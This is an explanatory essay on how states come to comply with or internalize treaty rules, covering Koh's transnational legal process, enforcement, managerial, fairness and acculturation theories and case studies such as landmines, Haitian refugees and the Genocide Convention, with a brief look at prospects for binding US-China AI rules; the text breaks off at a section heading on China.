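# Norm Internalization and Transnational Legal Process: How Treaty Rules Become Domestic Practice, and Whether AI Rules Could

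## What is the difference between complying with a treaty and obeying it?

Norm internalization is the process by which a rule from outside a country becomes part of that country's own law, policy or habits. A norm here is a shared standard of proper conduct for a given kind of actor, such as a state, an army or a company, whether or not it is written into law. Most specialists believe that states keep most of their treaties, even though no world government enforces them, courts can usually hear a dispute between states only if both sides consent, and sanctions are rare. International lawyers and political scientists study internalization because it may explain why states do so.

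The best-known statement of that belief comes from the American law professor Louis Henkin, who wrote in *How Nations Behave* (1968) that nearly all states respect nearly all of international law, and "almost all of their obligations almost all of the time". The legal scholar Anthony D'Amato thinks no sentence about international law has held up better, and asks why it should be true. In *Legitimacy in the International System* (1988), Thomas Franck, a specialist in international law at New York University, found it puzzling that states keep the law with very little coercion, when citizens who keep it live under police and courts.

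Whether Henkin was right is hard to establish. In *On Compliance*, the lawyers and former US officials Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes (1993) noted that people kept repeating his remark without evidence, and that it would be hard to design a count that supplied any. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but not Turkey or Jordan, and it is unclear how much compliance that record shows. They thought the cynical view, that states break treaties whenever it suits them, could not be tested in its general form either.

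Even an accurate count of compliance would not show whether a treaty achieved its purpose. Chayes and Chayes mention that the members of the International Whaling Commission kept fully to its quotas, but whale numbers still crashed because the quotas were too high. Problems like this led some political scientists to urge their colleagues to stop measuring compliance and leave it to the lawyers. The political scientist Tonya Putnam (2019) calls that an over-correction that makes it harder to see how law affects behavior at all. A count also cannot show why a state complied, because its conduct may match a rule for reasons that have nothing to do with the rule.

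### Driving on the left

In the late 1990s, Harold Koh, a Yale law professor who later served as the State Department's chief lawyer, sorted these reasons into four kinds. He used the example of a visitor to England who notices that everyone drives on the left and wonders why.

Drivers might all keep to the same side of the road by coincidence, because each happens to prefer it. This is implausible with millions of drivers, but it is fairly common with treaties. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. A country that has never had a nuclear program keeps that treaty without effort and would have behaved the same way without it.

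Or it could be conformity, where the drivers know the rule and follow it when that is convenient, but feel no duty to. A driver is conforming if they keep left because the oncoming traffic does, but would happily cross over on an empty road.

Koh uses "compliance" only for drivers who accept the rule to gain a reward or escape a penalty, for example to keep their insurance valid or avoid a fine. This narrow usage can cause confusion because almost everyone else, including the Chayeses, uses the word for any conduct that matches a rule.

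Koh calls the remaining case obedience. The driver has internalized the rule and keeps left at three in the morning with no other car in sight, probably without thinking about it. The word "obedience" is a little misleading, because in ordinary English it suggests submitting to someone's orders, whereas Koh means that the rule has become part of the driver's own values or routines.

An observer can tell the four drivers apart only when circumstances change, such as when the police leave or the right-hand lane turns out to be faster. For a treaty, the equivalent change might be a new government, an arms race or the departure of the inspectors.

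### What holds a changed habit in place

Koh's definitions of compliance and obedience closely resemble an older model from social psychology, whose origins Herbert Kelman describes in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006). In his doctoral research, seventh-grade students heard a message about comic books that contradicted their existing opinions, then wrote essays giving their own views. Some were strongly encouraged to agree with the speaker, including with a promised reward, while others had much more freedom. The students under pressure agreed more often in their essays, but separate questionnaires before and after showed that the freer students changed their minds more.

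Kelman soon found the contrast between outward agreement and private belief too simple. Religious converts and victims of "brainwashing" really believed new things, yet their beliefs depended heavily on outside support. Kelman therefore distinguished three processes. In compliance, a person accepts influence to get a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. In identification, they accept it to maintain a relationship that matters to their sense of who they are, either by imitating the other side or by meeting its expectations. In internalization, they accept it because the new behavior fits values they already hold.

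Compliance, identification and internalization differ in what sustains them. Kelman argued that compliance requires surveillance, and that identification requires the person to have the relationship in mind. Internalized behavior requires neither and tends to appear whenever the relevant values are at stake.

Kelman tested this in an experiment published in 1958. Black college freshmen each heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. One speaker seemed to control rewards and penalties, another seemed attractive, and a third seemed expert and trustworthy. The fourth, included for comparison, seemed none of these. The students then filled in one questionnaire under the speaker's surveillance, one with the speaker merely brought to mind, and one with neither. Students who heard the powerful speaker showed a changed opinion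 only under surveillance, while those who heard the attractive speaker showed it only when they had the speaker in mind. Those who heard the expert showed it under all three conditions.

The result is neat, but it is hard to extend to treaties because the subjects were individual students hearing a single recording. A state has no mind in which to hold a value. If it internalizes anything, it does so through the convictions of its officials and through statutes, budgets, manuals and court decisions, some of which can keep a rule in force even if the people who apply it have no feelings about it. Two of Kelman's qualifications do apply well to states. Internalized behavior tends to be more flexible and idiosyncratic than behavior under surveillance, so a country that has internalized a rule may well interpret it in its own way. Internalized values can also be overridden by competing ones.

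### Penalties, management and fairness

The oldest answer to Henkin's puzzle is that a state keeps a treaty as long as the expected penalty for breaking it outweighs the gain. This answer is rationalist, meaning that it explains what states do by interests, gains and losses that the analyst takes as given. Machiavelli advised rulers to break promises that had become harmful, and the realist school of international relations has followed that line since. Modern realists count softer penalties as well as sanctions. If one side cheats, the other may stop keeping its half of the bargain, and future partners may not trust the cheat. On this view, treaty drafters should make cheating easy to detect and the penalties for it heavy.

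Chayes and Chayes had two objections to this view. First, once the calculation includes reputation and reciprocity, an analyst can explain almost any decision after the fact, and nobody can show that a state kept a promise only because doing so served its interests. Second, sanctions are costly, hard to organize and of doubtful effect, so a theory built on them draws attention away from what diplomats spend their time doing.

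Their own answer, which became known as the managerial theory, assumes that states generally tend to keep their treaties. They defend this assumption as plausible and useful but do not claim to have proved it. Officials are short of time, and following an existing rule takes less of it than reassessing the rule's advantages and disadvantages every month. States choose which treaties to join, and years of bargaining among ministries and between governments shape what officials see as the national interest. Officials also generally feel that a treaty binds them. Inside a bureaucracy, they presume that the rule should be followed, so anyone who proposes an open violation has a lot of persuading to do.

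If that is right, most breaches need some explanation other than calculated cheating, and the Chayeses offer three. The first is ambiguity. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade forbade import quotas, so lawyers for the Nixon administration devised an arrangement under which private Japanese steelmakers "voluntarily" limited their sales to the United States. Competent lawyers could argue either side of whether that was a breach. The second is lack of capacity. A government may promise to cut sulfur dioxide emissions by 30 percent, but the sulfur comes from power stations and cars, so the government first needs legislation, detailed regulations and people to enforce them. The third is time. Many regulatory treaties call for social and economic changes that take years, and a country can appear to be in breach when it is only partway through them.

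Chayes and Chayes therefore proposed better ways of settling disputes about meaning, technical and financial help, and transparency. They saw these as parts of a process they called jawboning, which meant repeatedly pressing a government to explain its conduct until it had no excuses left. Their best example is a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, but this one stood about 700 kilometers from the nearest border. Soviet officials maintained for years that it tracked objects in space. They eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

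But talk was not the only pressure in that case, because the United States had also tied the radar to progress on future arms agreements. Japan accepted a temporary halt to whaling only when the United States threatened trade sanctions, after a long period of what the Chayeses themselves call fruitless exhortation. A third case, oil pollution from tankers, doesn't fit either theory well. Limits on how much oil a ship could discharge at sea achieved little for over two decades because nobody could check whether ships obeyed them. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate ballast tanks on new tankers. Compliance came close to 100 percent, largely because the new rule's design let port authorities see for themselves whether a ship had the tanks.

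Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), who defend enforcement, accept in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement. But they argue that this is often because states write treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. If they are right, much of what looks like compliance is what Koh calls coincidence.

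In *Fairness in International Law and Institutions* (1995), Franck explained obedience by fairness. He drew on research into why Americans obey the law, which found that people take on a duty to follow a rule when they think it is just or think the authority behind it is entitled to make it. He therefore divided fairness into two parts. Distributive justice concerns who gets what, and legitimacy concerns "right process", meaning that the community makes and applies the rule in a way its members accept as proper. The two can conflict, since legitimacy tends to favor order and justice often calls for change.

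On this account, four properties make a rule more legitimate and so strengthen its pull. Determinacy means that the rule's requirements are clear. Symbolic validation means that rituals and formalities mark the rule as authoritative. Coherence means that the rule treats like cases alike and fits the principles around it. Adherence means that it rests on accepted higher rules about how to make rules. Franck illustrates determinacy with the seabed. A 1958 convention let a coastal state claim the continental shelf to a depth of 200 meters, or beyond that to wherever exploitation was possible, so the boundary moved outward as drilling technology improved. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea replaced this definition with one based on distances and upper limits. Governments don't like to be seen plainly breaking a rule, so they will often "interpret" it to suit themselves instead, which is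 harder when the rule sets a measurable boundary than when its wording is vague.

The Chayeses were less sure that precision helps. Detail creates loopholes, as any tax code shows, and the North Atlantic Treaty has lasted with very general language. Both points seem right, and which matters more probably depends on how much the parties trust whoever will interpret the text.

### How the rule gets inside

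Even when a rule is clear and fair and diplomats are ready to discuss it patiently, someone in the national government still has to turn it into a statute, an order to the armed forces or a line in an inspector's checklist, and someone has to keep it there when a new minister wants it gone. Koh's 1997 essay, *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?*, focuses on this process. It discusses books by the Chayeses and by Franck and argues that both left out how an international rule enters domestic institutions. Koh fills this gap with a theory of transnational legal process, in which governments, courts, companies and campaigners interact over a rule, argue about what it means, and gradually build the result into national law and practice.

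The theory leans toward what political scientists call constructivist explanation, in which norms and interaction help form a state's interests. Koh offered it as completing the enforcement and management theories, so writers who list internalization as a third theory are best understood as naming a third mechanism. All three mechanisms can operate on one treaty in one country. A threat of sanctions may lead a government to sign, and talks may settle what the text requires. Ten years later, the rule may survive mainly because it is in a procurement manual and a ministry lawyer objects whenever anyone departs from it.

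This is difficult to show. Kelman could remove surveillance by handing out a different questionnaire, but nobody can do that to a state. The evidence has to come from cases where the pressure on a government changed and we can see whether its conduct changed too.

The question matters for artificial intelligence because the leading AI powers have made general promises to one another but accepted very few binding duties. The United States and China both joined the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which recognizes serious risks from advanced AI but creates no legal obligations. A year later Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, again without a treaty. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI does bind the states that ratify it, but it exempts national security. The United States signed it in September 2024,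 and China did not. As of late 2026 the two countries have no binding treaty with each other on advanced AI. If they conclude one, it will face the sulfur dioxide problem. Most of the conduct it is meant to change will be that of companies and their engineers, so the two governments will have to get the rule into domestic law and company routine before it changes much.

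## How does an international rule become part of a country's own law and routine?

People usually tell the history of international law as a story about governments dealing with each other, which Koh calls the horizontal story. For human rights law, he finds this story mostly a record of failure, full of declarations that bind nobody and committees that cannot enforce anything. In a lecture printed as *How Is International Human Rights Law Enforced?* (1999), he added a vertical story. Suppose Canada wants Japan to join a treaty banning landmines. Canadian diplomats will talk to Japanese diplomats, which is the horizontal part. At the same time, campaigners, international organizations and private citizens will argue about why Japan should accept the rule, and it may gradually work its way down into Japanese law. Koh had sketched this theory in his 1994 Roscoe Pound Lecture, printed in 1996,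 and developed it in his 1997 essay on why nations obey.

### Three stages, repeated

The process starts when one party provokes a dispute, for example when a refugee group sues a ministry or a campaign takes a government before a UN committee. Koh calls this stage interaction. It has to happen in a forum that can state what the law means, because its purpose is to force the next stage, interpretation. Treaties use general words, and a government accused of a breach will often argue that the words don't cover its case. The forum has to decide whether they do. In the third stage, internalization, the party that provoked the dispute tries to get the new interpretation built into the other side's own system. Koh sometimes counts obedience as a fourth stage.

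An international rule rarely becomes part of a country's law after only one round of interaction, interpretation and internalization. *Why Transnational Law Matters* (Koh, 2006) describes repeated cycles and uses commercial law to show how far a rule can travel. Mediterranean merchants developed customs for trading with one another, and English merchants brought them home, where they entered the common law. They then passed into American common law and later into the commercial codes of 49 states. In 1988 they came back to the United States as a treaty on the international sale of goods.

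Koh argues that enough of these cycles can change the state itself. He sees national interests and identities as products of culture, ideology and learning, so a government that takes part in legal argument year after year may come to want different things. His best example is South Africa, an outlaw state that remade itself under a constitution full of international human rights norms. But he also says that South Africa first faced a long period of sanctions and other outside pressure, and South Africans had fought apartheid at home for decades. The case shows that a state's identity can change, but it is much less clear how much of the change came from legal argument.

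Koh thinks that non-democracies can go through this process too. Even Libya, which he calls a rogue state, carefully followed the commercial rules on letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay exporters. He thinks that how much a state takes part in the process matters more than its type of government. However, his detailed cases are mostly American, with one from Britain, and in both countries campaigners can sue the government and lobby the legislature. He says little about how a rule would get from the second stage to the third in a country where they can't.

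### The people and offices that carry a rule

Koh listed the agents of this process in *The 1998 Frankel Lecture*, and in his account the campaign against landmines involved most of them. It began with norm entrepreneurs, people or groups outside government who mobilize opinion behind a rule. William Wilberforce was one in the fight against the slave trade, and so were the activists who met in Washington in 1991 and founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Norm entrepreneurs look for governmental norm sponsors, officials who use their position to promote the rule. Senator Patrick Leahy got Congress to ban American exports of landmines for a year, and Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, later took up the cause of a full ban. A transnational issue network grew around them, Koh's term for the contacts among campaigners, officials, academics and foundations in different countries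 who work on the same problem and look for political solutions.

A network still needs somewhere to turn its demand into law. Koh calls such places law-declaring forums, and he includes courts, legislatures, treaty conferences, nongovernmental organizations and legal scholars. Together they form an interpretive community that defines the rule and decides what counts as breaking it. The landmine campaigners thought the UN-sponsored talks were getting nowhere, so they and some friendly governments set up their own forum, the Ottawa process. It produced a treaty in 1997, which more than 120 countries soon signed.

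The remaining two agents work mainly inside a government. Bureaucratic compliance procedures are the offices and routines, such as legal advisers and standard operating procedures, that check policy against the rule. Koh compares them to the procedures companies adopt for workplace safety or sexual harassment. Issue linkages are connections between areas of law that make a rule adopted for one purpose also govern another.

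Koh illustrates a linkage with a minor incident at sea. In 1988 President Reagan extended American territorial waters from three miles to twelve. By 1992 the United States was stopping boats of Haitian refugees on the high seas and sending the passengers straight home, but it gave a hearing to anyone who reached its territorial waters. That November the Coast Guard stopped a boat ten miles off Florida and began planning to return the people on board. Then a Justice Department official learned of a 1988 legal opinion on the new limit. The Coast Guard consulted the State and Justice Departments and brought the boat ashore.

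This is better evidence than many of Koh's larger cases, because the rule conflicted with what the government was trying to do that week, and officials followed it without a court order or a foreign threat. But it concerns a single boat, and the United States had proclaimed the rule for itself.

### Social, political and legal internalization

Koh distinguishes three ways a country can internalize an international rule. Social internalization means that the public accepts the rule as legitimate and generally follows it. Political internalization means that the country's political elite accepts it and argues for making it government policy. Legal internalization means that the rule enters domestic law through executive action, legislation or the courts. A president or ministry can change policy by order. Lobbying can produce a statute or constitutional provision that officials must obey like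 any other domestic law. Litigation can lead judges to read the international rule into existing law. One established way American judges do this is by interpreting an ambiguous statute so that it doesn't conflict with international law.

Public acceptance, court rulings and legislation can come in different orders. The United States led the drafting of the Genocide Convention in 1948 but did not ratify it and write it into its own law until 1988, long after the American public had accepted the norm. Britain ratified the European Convention on Human Rights in the early 1950s, and its courts absorbed parts of it over the following decades. When the courts would go no further, a political campaign pushed for legislation, and Parliament enacted the convention's rights in 1998.

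Koh's example of the judicial route is *Filártiga v. Peña-Irala*. In 1980 a federal appeals court in New York allowed a Paraguayan family to sue a Paraguayan official for torture committed in Paraguay. It relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a little-used law from 1789. Human rights lawyers, including Koh and his students, then brought similar suits against other foreign officials who came to the United States. They won judgments of $47.5 million against a former Guatemalan defense minister and $41 million against a former dictator of Haiti. Supporters of the Torture Victim Protection Act cited the court rulings as precedents, and Congress passed it in 1992. Koh adds that drafting and enacting this law helped persuade skeptical officials in the first Bush administration to accept the UN Convention against Torture.

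The dates support only part of that last claim. The Senate approved the convention in October 1990, more than a year before the act passed, so only the act's drafting could have helped win the Senate's consent. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the 1789 statute is presumed not to apply to conduct in other countries, which ruled out most suits of the kind *Filártiga* had allowed, but the 1992 act, which Congress wrote to cover torture abroad, is still in force.

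### The Haitian boats

The Haitian litigation shows all the stages in one case, including a failure at the middle stage. Koh writes about it as one of the refugees' lawyers. The United States had accepted the Refugee Convention's rule against returning refugees to their persecutors, and Congress had put the rule into the immigration statute, so the country had formally internalized it. When Haitians began to flee by boat in 1991, the government returned them anyway, arguing that the rule did not apply outside American territory.

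Koh and his students provoked the interaction by suing, and asked the courts to interpret the rule as applying on the high seas. In 1993 the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that it did not, which left the government free to continue the returns. The refugees' supporters turned to other forums. The UN refugee agency and the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights condemned the returns, and members of Congress tried to overturn the ruling by legislation. The Congressional Black Caucus and the lobbying group TransAfrica campaigned for a safe haven for the Haitians. In the fall of 1994 the Clinton administration changed its Haitian policy and sent in troops, who restored the elected president. A year later, after first resisting, it admitted Cuban refugees it had been holding in offshore camps. Koh concluded that the government's stated policy was still a problem but its practice had moved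 closer to international law.

Koh is probably right that the campaign mattered, but it is hard to call the result internalization of the refugee rule. In his terms, it looks closer to conformity than to obedience. The Supreme Court's reading remained the law, so a later administration could send boats back again. Much of the improvement came from changing the government that Haitians were fleeing, and an administration that only wanted fewer boats off Florida might have done that too.

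### Why a rule might stay

Koh thinks internalized rules last mostly because of how institutions work. Like the Chayeses, he expects officials to follow a rule by default once it is in their standard procedures. Institutions are also path-dependent, meaning that each choice builds on earlier ones and makes it harder to go back. Politicians don't want to look as though they are breaking domestic law. And because legal obligations are connected, one breach tends to lead to others. Koh compares the resulting patterns to riverbeds that channel conduct. A government that departs from them meets resistance, and its own agencies or interest groups may press it to return. His theory still includes interest, since he describes the resulting motive as "perceived self-interest that becomes institutional habit". But he objects to the idea that a state recalculates its interest every time, which he likens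 to a driver deciding at each red light, as if for the first time, whether to stop.

When President Obama nominated Koh to be the State Department's chief lawyer, a critic on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy complained that officials in Koh's theory become habituated "by a process that Koh does not explain". The complaint is partly unfair, because Koh does name the lawyers, procedures and linkages that are supposed to produce the habit. His fullest illustration is the seatbelt. Drivers who had never worn one started to do so because of tickets, insurance and slogans, and because they thought of themselves as law-abiding. Regulators wrote the requirement into vehicle standards, carmakers installed alarms that sounded until the driver buckled up, and Koh's children now wear seatbelts as a matter of course.

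Koh's account of how a habit forms is believable, but he says that all these causes worked in combination and does not try to separate them. He also does not say which kinds of rule become habits, how long that takes, or how anyone could tell that the tickets were no longer needed. A government would want to know these things before relying on the process, so the critic has a point here.

The same critic accused Koh of arguing from hand-picked examples, all of which favored liberal causes and some of which did not last. Koh had called the dispute over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty a success before George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty. The critic also asked what Koh would do about international rules that Americans dislike, such as a UN resolution against defaming religion. Koh had answered such objections by saying that the process is not about counting the countries on each side.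 That may be a good reason to reject a bad rule, but it leaves him without a clear test for which rules a country should internalize.

A theory of repeated cycles is also hard to disprove, because any defeat may turn out to be an early round. The Supreme Court ruled against the Haitians in 1993, and in a lecture five years later Koh treated that loss as a step toward better practice. He argues that nobody says burglary laws are unenforced because burglaries happen. He admits that his process works only "sporadically" and lists Cambodia, Bosnia and Rwanda among its spectacular failures. He thinks lawyers should study the successes anyway, as doctors learned from early successes against polio. This is reasonable advice to lawyers, but the burglary comparison is a weaker defense of the theory, because police can count burglaries, whereas Koh gives no way to tell a failed process from a slow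 one.

### Predictions made in advance

Looking at cases where Koh made a prediction before he knew the outcome, such as landmines, helps avoid the problem of selected examples. In 1998 he reported that the United States had promised to stop using antipersonnel mines everywhere except Korea by 2003 and to sign the treaty by 2006, and he thought it might fully internalize the ban within a decade. The United States never signed. The promises were executive policy, the easiest kind of legal internalization to reverse, and later presidents alternately loosened and tightened the policy.

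Hebron, a Palestinian city in the West Bank, was a riskier example. Benjamin Netanyahu had won Israel's 1996 election as a critic of the Oslo accords, which a Labor government had made with the Palestine Liberation Organization. In January 1997 his government nevertheless signed a protocol to withdraw from most of Hebron. Koh's essay of that year presented this as a result of transnational legal process, with Israel's earlier commitments constraining a leader who had opposed them.

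Israeli troops did leave about four fifths of Hebron. But Israel had also agreed to further withdrawals elsewhere in the West Bank by mid-1998, and these stalled until a new agreement at Wye River, Maryland, revived them in October 1998. Netanyahu's government carried out the first phase and suspended the rest in December. In 2002, during the second Palestinian uprising, Israeli forces went back into the part of Hebron they had left. The 1997 protocol's division of the city survived formally. But American mediators had pushed hard for the protocol's signature, and little in the later record suggests that complying with Oslo had become routine for Israeli governments.

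### The Trump administrations

Donald Trump's election tested the theory on a much larger scale, because he openly wanted to leave many international commitments. During his first term, Koh told an Australian audience that when compliance is the default, it is hard for a new administration to change course merely because of campaign pledges (Lawyers Weekly, *Despite Trump, US respect for international law can prevail*). Koh also turned the theory into a program, which Fatima (2018), in *Trump vs. International Law*, summarizes as saying that states, courts, officials and campaigners should use the process to make withdrawal too difficult or too politically damaging. Murphy (2018), in an essay also titled *Trump vs. International Law*, called the result "an unabashedly progressive manifesto" that also explained why many of Trump's early initiatives had failed.

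The record of Trump's first term was mixed. Koh's *Concentration of Power in the Executive* (2025) lists at least ten agreements and bodies from which the administration announced its withdrawal, including the Paris climate agreement, the Iran nuclear deal and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The administration also threatened to leave the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), a trade agreement with South Korea, the World Trade Organization and NATO, but it replaced NAFTA with a new agreement and stayed in the other three. The trade agreements had implementing statutes and industries organized around them, and NATO had decades of joint military planning. Koh would expect this pattern if deeper internalization makes exit harder, but it would also appear if presidents avoid the exits that would hurt them most. In *Review of Harold Hongju Koh, The Trump Administration and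 International Law* (2019), Goldsmith concluded that Koh had overstated how much transnational legal process held Trump back.

In *Why Should We Care About International Law?* (2020), the international lawyer Monica Hakimi accepted that international law can be useful but found Koh's claims for it overdrawn or unsubstantiated. For instance, Koh credits international law with a system to end war, but the law permits military operations in a wide range of circumstances, such as self-defense or with the consent of the state where they take place. Anyone who praises the law's results therefore has to defend those permissions as well. A country can internalize a rule thoroughly and gain little if the rule is a poor one, as the whaling quotas were. Hakimi also thinks obedience is too narrow a measure of law's value. She thinks much of that value comes from giving people in different countries a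 shared and fairly constructive way to argue about the use of public power, which she thought Trump was damaging.

Koh repeated his prediction just before the second term in *National Security Resilience and Reform*, writing that domestic and international law had together created patterns of lawful behavior "that even a willful and lawless president cannot easily discard". He expected friction from the courts, the states, whistleblowers and foreign governments, and thought that even loyal appointees might come to favor engagement with the world. He also pointed to friction that Congress had created deliberately through a statute forbidding the president to leave NATO without its permission.

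By the fall of 2025, Koh was describing a worse situation. In its first months, the new administration had fired 17 inspectors general and the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and had ordered that only the president's and attorney general's readings of the law would control within the executive branch. Koh wrote that government lawyers had spent generations expanding presidential power on the assumption that any president would have "some internalized limit". Lower courts issued more than 100 rulings against early initiatives, but the internal checks had depended on people whom the president could dismiss. The order on legal readings also undermined interpretation, the second stage of Koh's process, because it gave the final say inside the executive branch to the officials whom the process was supposed to restrain.

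United States foreign policy since then has also fit the prediction poorly. *Trump 2.0* (Mohanty and Ranjan, 2026) recounts that the country has withdrawn from 66 international organizations, 31 of them UN bodies. Leaving an organization can be lawful, so this does not prove that Washington was breaking rules it had internalized, but it does show how little stood in the way of leaving. The uses of force are harder to excuse, and Chatham House's *President Trump may disregard international law* (2026) finds no ready legal justification for several of them, including the intervention in Venezuela and the attack on Iran's nuclear installations.

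Hakimi and Cogan (2025), in *The End of the U.S.-Backed International Order*, argue that international law has authority but cannot carry out its own policies, and that it works best when powerful states choose to support it. Koh's theory leaves too little room for this explanation. On that view, American habits of compliance rested partly on a political commitment to the postwar order and became easier to break once that commitment weakened. Mohanty and Ranjan accept that officials following Koh's process blunted several of Trump's first-term policies, but they think the second term is overcoming that resistance. They warn that path dependence can also work in the other direction, because successful withdrawals and breaches may become the new routine, and a later government that wanted to reverse them would then face resistance.

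## Do states change through coercion, persuasion or pressure to conform?

Koh listed the things that turned seatbelts into a habit, but he did not separate them. Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks, two American law professors, tried to separate the influences behind treaty compliance in *How to Influence States* (2004), an article about human rights law. They thought most treaty design assumed that a government has to be either forced or convinced. They added a third possibility, that governments often change because others have and they don't want to stand out.

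### What changes, and for how long

In coercion, other states change a government's incentives by threatening to punish it for breaking a rule or offering to reward it for keeping the rule. The United States did this when it threatened Japan with trade sanctions over whaling. Officials still want what they wanted before, so the new conduct should last only while someone keeps up the pressure. In their 2013 book, Goodman and Jinks renamed coercion "material inducement", which is clearer because it covers rewards as well as threats.

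Persuasion changes what officials believe. They consider the rule on its merits and decide that it is right or that it will work. Nobody needs to monitor them afterward, although a good counterargument or new officials could undo the change.

In *International Law and State Socialization*, Goodman and Jinks (2005) call their third mechanism acculturation, in which a state takes on the beliefs and behavior of the culture around it without actively weighing either their merits or the material costs and benefits of going along. The state's social standing and its picture of itself change. Coercion, persuasion and acculturation closely match Kelman's compliance, internalization and identification, respectively.

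Acculturation can happen in several ways. One is mimicry, where a government that is unsure what to do copies what other governments have. The political scientist Martha Finnemore found that after UNESCO promoted science-policy offices, many countries set them up, including some with very few scientists. Another is identification, where officials think of their country as modern or liberal and do what they believe such countries do. A third is status-seeking, where officials want praise from other states and fear embarrassment. The pressure comes partly from other people and partly from the discomfort of acting against one's self-image. It should grow with the size of the reference group, its importance to the target and how much contact they have.

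Goodman and Jinks describe acculturation as incomplete internalization, because a government can conform in public without accepting the rule in private. Koh took this to mean that acculturation was a halfway stage between coercion and persuasion. Goodman and Jinks replied that acculturation is a process and can end in full acceptance, since officials may come to take a rule so much for granted that they never ask whether it is a good one.

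They also argued that acculturation is slow but durable, and that coercion and persuasion have trouble sustaining a change without some acculturation. They cite a 1977 laboratory study by the sociologist Lynne Zucker, in which people in a dark room judged how far a stationary point of light had moved. When Zucker presented an earlier participant as the holder of an office in an organization, newcomers were more likely to adopt that person's inflated estimates, pass them on and stick to them later. The study is suggestive, but its subjects had nothing to lose by agreeing, whereas a government under pressure to give up a weapon has a lot to lose.

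### The Home Office and the Genocide Convention

In *Do States Socialize?* (2005), a comment in the *Duke Law Journal*, the Columbia international lawyer José Alvarez complained that the theory left out individual people. He tested it against a study by the legal historian Brian Simpson, who had used British government archives to work out why Britain took so long to join the Genocide Convention. Britain had just helped defeat a genocidal regime and was not trying to keep open an option to commit genocide, yet it nearly voted against the convention in 1948 and did not join until 1970.

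Much of the delay came from a dispute between two ministries. The Home Office worried about political asylum and about having to extradite people to governments pursuing a vendetta. The Foreign Office worried more about Britain's reputation. Britain voted in favor in 1948. Just before the vote, the attorney general, Hartley Shawcross, had cabled the foreign secretary that Britain would otherwise be in a minority with the Slav states and South Africa, and would deserve the criticism it got.

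Ratification was harder, partly because the United States had not ratified either, which made Britain less conspicuous. The Home Office offered to accept the treaty with a reservation on asylum. The Foreign Office's legal adviser, Gerald Fitzmaurice, refused because he thought reservations on the substance of a treaty were wrong in principle. In 1955 a Foreign Office official complained of "solid obstruction of the kind that only the Home Office can produce". The dispute continued until a new Labour government reversed the policy.

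Alvarez showed that all three mechanisms can fit this story. A believer in acculturation will point to Shawcross's cable and the later fear of being among the last holdouts. A believer in persuasion will point to Jewish organizations and a Jewish member of Parliament who refused to let the convention die. A realist will say that none of it mattered much, because by 2005 Britain had received only one extradition request under the treaty, for the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet, and the genocide charges were dropped. Alvarez wrote that people, not states, do the socializing, and he thought the typology also left out things that anyone who has worked in government would recognize, such as turf battles, stubborn individuals and lawyers' objections.

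Goodman and Jinks accepted that last point, agreeing that a state's practice reflects what has happened to particular individuals and that their theory did not yet specify which individuals, or under what conditions. But they defended studying states in the aggregate, because a researcher who studied how a hundred countries wrote their constitutions would find a hundred different stories and might not notice that the constitutions were becoming more alike.

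Alvarez also doubted that British officials had copied anyone without thinking. They had argued about extradition, asylum and the drafting of new legislation, and would have said they were serving British interests. Goodman and Jinks answered that acculturated officials do think, but more about embarrassment and belonging than about the rule's merits or material effects. This answer makes acculturation more believable but harder to distinguish from coercion, because embarrassment is also a harm that officials may try to avoid, and Shawcross seems to have been weighing it. The case is also a limited test of whether a treaty can change conduct because, as Goodman and Jinks point out, Britain accepted the ban on genocide throughout, and the ministries were arguing over procedure.

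### When arguments change minds

It is easier to study persuasion by talking to the people who were supposedly persuaded. The political scientist Jeffrey Checkel did this with new European standards on citizenship and minority rights in the 1990s. He wanted to know when an official changes their mind because of an argument, as opposed to a threat or a bargain. Checkel (2001), in *Why Comply?*, drew five conditions from social psychology:

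- The official faces a new and uncertain situation, such as an unfamiliar issue, a crisis or a serious policy failure.
- The official has few firm beliefs that conflict with the message.
- The persuader has authority in a group that the official belongs to or wants to join.
- The persuader argues seriously and does not lecture or make demands.
- They talk in private, away from political pressure.

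Checkel's *Persuasion in International Institutions* compares two expert committees of the Council of Europe, a human rights organization of European states. One dealt with national minorities, a subject the war in Bosnia had made highly contentious. At an early session, France and Turkey both declared that they had none. Members traded concessions for five years and hardly tried to persuade each other. The other committee dealt with nationality law, then a dull subject. In a small working group, its members discussed what nationality meant, and at least two of them seem to have fundamentally rethought their views. Both efforts led to a convention, so governments can write a treaty without anyone changing their mind.

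Ukraine and Germany differed in a similar way in how they adopted the standards. Moscow had made the major decisions in Soviet times, so newly independent Ukraine had few citizenship experts of its own. Petro Chaliy, who ran the citizenship department in the president's administration, had been an academic working on constitutional law and local self-government. He was more open to Western advisers' arguments than most German politicians were. Germany's 1913 citizenship law was based on descent, an idea many Germans identified with. Change there came mainly through pressure from churches, trade unions, the liberal press and citizens' groups. Politicians took this pressure into account without necessarily being convinced.

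Checkel could not directly observe whether people had been persuaded, so he checked their accounts against other evidence. For the 2001 study he interviewed 85 participants, some of them twice. He asked those who had been in small meetings to rank how well coercion, bargaining, imitation and persuasion described what happened there. He compared the answers with confidential documents and with what the same people said elsewhere, assuming that someone only pretending to be convinced would give different reasons to different audiences. He also compared Chaliy's writings from before and after the Western advice.

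This is good evidence that persuasion happens, but weaker evidence about what causes it. The nationality group was small, private and uncontroversial, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered, as Checkel admits. Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink reached the opposite conclusion about privacy when they studied human rights campaigns. They found that politicians who endorse rights in public can get trapped by their own words and eventually come to believe them. Checkel doubts this because nobody has explained how the politicians get from saying it to believing it.

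### China in the arms control talks

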